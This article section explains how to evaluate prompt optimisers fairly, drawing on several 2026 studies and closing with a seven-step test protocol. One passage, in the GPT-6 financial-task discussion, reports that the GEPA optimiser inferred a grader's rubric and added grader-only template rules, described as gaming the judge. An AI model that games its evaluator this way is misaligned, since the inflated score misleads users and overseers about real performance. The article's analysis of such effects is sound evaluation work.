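The test is still useful when it finds little or no gain. Luck pushes up the best candidate's score, so if none of 20 varied prompts gains even 2 points, the task probably has little room for improvement. If one does, a second check should compare only the best candidate with the plain prompt on a few hundred new questions.

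### Strong reasoning models

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested whether optimised prompts improve newer models that reason before they answer. They used four kinds of optimiser, including GEPA and ESPO, mainly on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash, with some runs on OpenAI's GPT-6. In most tests, the optimised prompts did no better than the plain one. On a financial analysis task, for example, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 0.667 with the plain prompt, and GEPA changed the score by 0.002.

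One kind of search, which started from a prompt already altered by fixed rules to suit the model, made performance much worse. In three runs on the financial task, the final score was only 0.13 to 0.14. Comparing the searched prompt with the plain one would have revealed the problem immediately.

Yang and Li divide headroom into three types according to what holds the score back:

- Knowledge. The model doesn't know the facts or methods it needs. On 30 held-out problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, every prompt got two or three right. On 190 questions from GPQA Diamond, five kinds of prompt scored between 85.3% and 86.8%.
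- Output length. The model runs out of tokens. With a limit of 150 tokens, the score fell to about 0.15 and no optimiser raised it.
- Protocol. The model could do the task but misreads the instructions or uses the wrong format. This is the type that a better prompt can fix, and it matches what happened on HelpSteer2.

The distinction is useful because the first two problems usually have other remedies, such as giving the model documents to consult or raising the token limit. The distinction is less clear for output length than Yang and Li suggest, since Huang and colleagues found that asking for brevity helped some models finish before a limit.

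The evidence for "no gain" is weak, however. By default, each search had 5 examples to learn from, 8 to choose between candidates and 20 for the final test. A search with five examples may well find nothing on a task where a larger one would succeed. Yang and Li treat differences under 0.01 as noise because repeated runs of the same prompt varied by about 0.007. Those runs all used the same questions, so that figure leaves out the variation that comes from which 20 questions were chosen for the test. The GPQA Diamond result is stronger because it used 190 questions. A large gain would probably have been visible, though a gain of three or four points might not have been.

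An exception was the financial task with GPT-6, where GEPA raised the score by a reported 0.14. The two scores quoted with that figure, 0.8914 and 0.7039, differ by 0.19. Yang and Li probably meant the re-scored value for GEPA's prompt, 0.8441, which is 0.14 above 0.7039.

GEPA inferred part of the grader's rubric from its feedback and wrote it into a style section of the prompt for this task. The section required the summary to follow one of two templates and warned that violations would score zero. Removing it lowered the score by 0.035. Yang and Li count this part of the gain as gaming the judge and the remaining 0.105 as better instructions. Whether "gaming" is a fair label depends on what the user wants. If readers of the summary need one of those templates, GEPA found a missing requirement, much as the optimisers on HelpSteer2 found the need for JSON. If only the grader requires them,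 the 0.035 is worthless. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the prompt to judge which one applies.

The service behind the model can also change the result. Yang and Li found that a commercial gateway had sometimes sent their GPT-6 requests to another model during outages. In a separate incident, one unchanged prompt scored about 0.87 on GPQA questions and 0.65 two days later. That drop is much larger than any gain in the study, so running the plain prompt on Monday and the optimised one on Wednesday could favour either prompt, regardless of which is better.

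### Requirements that the score ignores

A prompt usually contains several requirements, but an optimiser's score may cover only one, such as answering correctly. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the main runs, a practice called preregistration. This stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result.

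Han and Kim's plain prompt for HotpotQA required Claude Haiku 4.5 to return only a single JSON object, cite paragraphs from the supplied text, write "UNANSWERABLE" if the text lacked the answer, and use at most 20 words. GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad then rewrote the prompt, scoring each version only by whether its answers exactly matched the key. Responses were limited to 200 tokens. For each requirement, Han and Kim took the number of test items where the response newly broke it and subtracted the number where the response newly met it.

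By the preregistered measure, all three optimisers did damage. Accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, while the net rate of citation failures rose by 11 to 42 points. The failures in citation, length and abstention rose and fell together across runs, which suggested a common cause. Han and Kim looked at the responses and found that many had reached the 200-token limit before giving any answer. Their rule counted a response with no JSON object as a failure on every requirement at once. They then ran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

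| HotpotQA | Token limit | Plain | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable answer | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net change in citation failures | 200 | – | +22.3 points | +41.6 points | +10.7 points |
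| Net change in citation failures | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

With more room, the damage to citations disappeared and MIPROv2 went from last place to first. The optimised prompts had led Haiku to write out its reasoning before the JSON object. Searches guided only by the score had produced a form of chain of thought, even though the prompt nearly always still contained the instruction to return only JSON. The reasoning may well have caused much of the gain on these two-step questions, but Han and Kim did not test it separately. Some of the gain may also come from matching the answer key's wording, since an exact-match score gives no credit for a right answer that is worded differently.

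With the optimised prompts, between 26% and 62% of responses at 1,024 tokens still broke the format rule by beginning with reasoning, which a strict parser would reject. Haiku also broke the rule in more than 90% of its responses to the plain prompt, mostly by wrapping the JSON in code-block marks, which are easy to strip.

The truncation explanation came after the planned analysis, but all 1,629 unreadable responses in the study were exactly 200 tokens long, and the second run confirmed the explanation. The results are for one target model, and the large effects come from one task. On SQuAD 2.0, another set of questions about supplied texts, the optimised prompts made the model slightly better at recognising unanswerable questions.

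Adding the ignored requirements to the search caused new problems. In one version, any response that broke a requirement scored zero. Strictly valid output rose to over 70% with GEPA and TextGrad, but exact match was 6 points lower for GEPA and 14 points lower for TextGrad than without the rule. MIPROv2 returned the plain prompt every time. Another version rejected any candidate prompt with a net increase in failures on any requirement. It rejected all 21 candidates on HotpotQA, and sometimes rejected even the plain prompt when one or two answers changed between runs. A developer who can accept reasoning before the JSON would do better to raise the token limit and extract the JSON from the response.

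### Rules that are too narrow

A prompt can pass a holdout test and still fail on slightly different questions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, describe how optimisers that learn from errors collect narrow rules. On a task of counting objects, "list each item before counting" helps with any question. A rule that tomatoes count as vegetables helps only when there are tomatoes. They define a prompt's inefficiency as

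length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

where the scope of a rule is the degree to which it applies across questions. A 400-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 40, and one with a scope of 0.3 has 280. The measure is mainly a way of describing the problem, because nobody can calculate scope exactly.

TextReg adds two checks to a search like TextGrad's. Before each rewrite, a model sorts the criticism into general rules, patches for single cases and comments on style, and keeps only the general rules. Rules that recur get more weight. After the rewrite, the program checks whether the prompt has become longer or narrower. If it has, the program adds an instruction to make the next version shorter or more general.

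Fu and colleagues searched for prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They also searched on GSM8K and tested on two other sets of word problems. Qwen2.5 7B was the target during the search, and four other small models took the final tests. These are the results with five objects, averaged over four searches, with the plain prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning:

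| Model | Deduction, plain | TextGrad | TextReg | Tracking, plain | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 51.6% | 51.3% | 55.3% | 42.0% | 38.2% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 59.8% | 61.1% | 58.8% | 69.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.6% | 42.1% | 53.3% | 35.6% | 45.9% | 54.3% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 57.0% | 46.1% | 57.9% | 89.6% | 83.6% | 94.1% |

TextGrad's prompts scored below the plain prompt in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and test. TextReg's did so in two, both with Phi-3.5 Mini on word problems. This is good evidence that a searched prompt can score lower than a simple request for steps when conditions change. It is weaker evidence that narrow rules are the cause, because the task and the model changed at the same time, and TextGrad's prompts may have suited Qwen2.5 but not the other models. All of these are small models from 2024, so the size of the effect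 may be different today.

A list of edits that are likely to backfire would help, but the edit-level study by Gong and Wen can't yet provide one, because only two of its 60 associations survived correction. Its abstract reports that edits that make a prompt more complex are associated with worse performance in mathematics. That pattern is exploratory, since none of the associations for mathematics passed the correction. Eleven of the 60 associations looked significant without it, and about three would do so by chance even if no edit had any effect.

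In a separate set of 15 tests, adding instructions such as "make sure to" or "ensure" was associated with a 10.3-point drop in mathematics accuracy, and this result held after correction. Most of the drop came from MultiArith, where the unadjusted drop was 27.7 points over 64 edits, compared with 1.9 points over 14 edits on GSM8K. Mathematics accuracy was already 97%, so it had much more room to fall than to rise. The result is a reason to check such additions carefully on an easy task, but not a general rule against them.

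### A test protocol

The main result of a comparison should be two counts: the questions that the new prompt fixed and those that it broke. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, report both for an optimiser of their own. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a rough test:

z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken)

A value above about 2 is unlikely to be luck. Three of their results show how much the counts add:

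| Task and target model | Test questions | Fixed | Broken | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | 2.7 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | 1.1 |
| Hearsay (legal classification), GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −0.2 |

On the hearsay task, the number of correct answers changed by only one, but 17 answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Those switches would matter to a developer whose users rely on the old answers.

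The number of questions needed depends on the smallest gain that would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, the paired formula gives roughly these figures:

| Real gain | Prompts disagree on 10% of questions | Prompts disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,000 questions | 3,900 questions |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 |

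With these in hand, a test can go as follows.

1. Write a good plain prompt first. It should state the task, every requirement and the output format, and ask for steps if the model doesn't already reason. Otherwise the search may get credit for adding a sentence about JSON.

2. Set the holdout questions aside before the search begins. Questions about the same document, customer or topic should stay on the same side of the split. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that related questions can make the true standard error three times as large as the usual formula suggests, so 500 questions about 20 documents carry much less information than 500 separate ones.

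3. Run the search at least three times with different random seeds. Choose one prompt by its validation score, but test the winners of all the runs on the holdout set and report every result. If one search gains 8 points and two lose 3, the method is unreliable even if the chosen prompt is good.

4. Run the plain and the searched prompt on the same holdout questions on the same day, with the same model version, effort setting and token limit. Record which model the provider says it used. If responses vary, ask each question several times and average the scores. In an example that Miller works through, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's average score, and no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging together can reveal differences several times smaller. Running the plain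 prompt twice shows how many answers change by chance.

5. Check everything the score leaves out. That includes the format, the length, the citations, refusals where the answer is unknown, and the number of responses that are unreadable or cut short. Cost belongs here too. The prompt that Lumer and colleagues tested used about a third more tokens per query than the original, because it led the system to retrieve more text.

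6. Read the winning prompt. Delete memorised answers, rules about single cases and anything that serves only the grader, then check on validation questions that the shorter version does as well. Do this before the holdout test, so that the test covers the prompt that will go into use. A small set of harder or slightly different questions will show whether the remaining rules still help there.

7. Keep the plain prompt and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. HelpSteer2 went from a clear success on Haiku to almost no gain on Nova Lite, and a newer model may already do by default what the old prompt had to request. If the plain prompt now does as well, the searched one can go.
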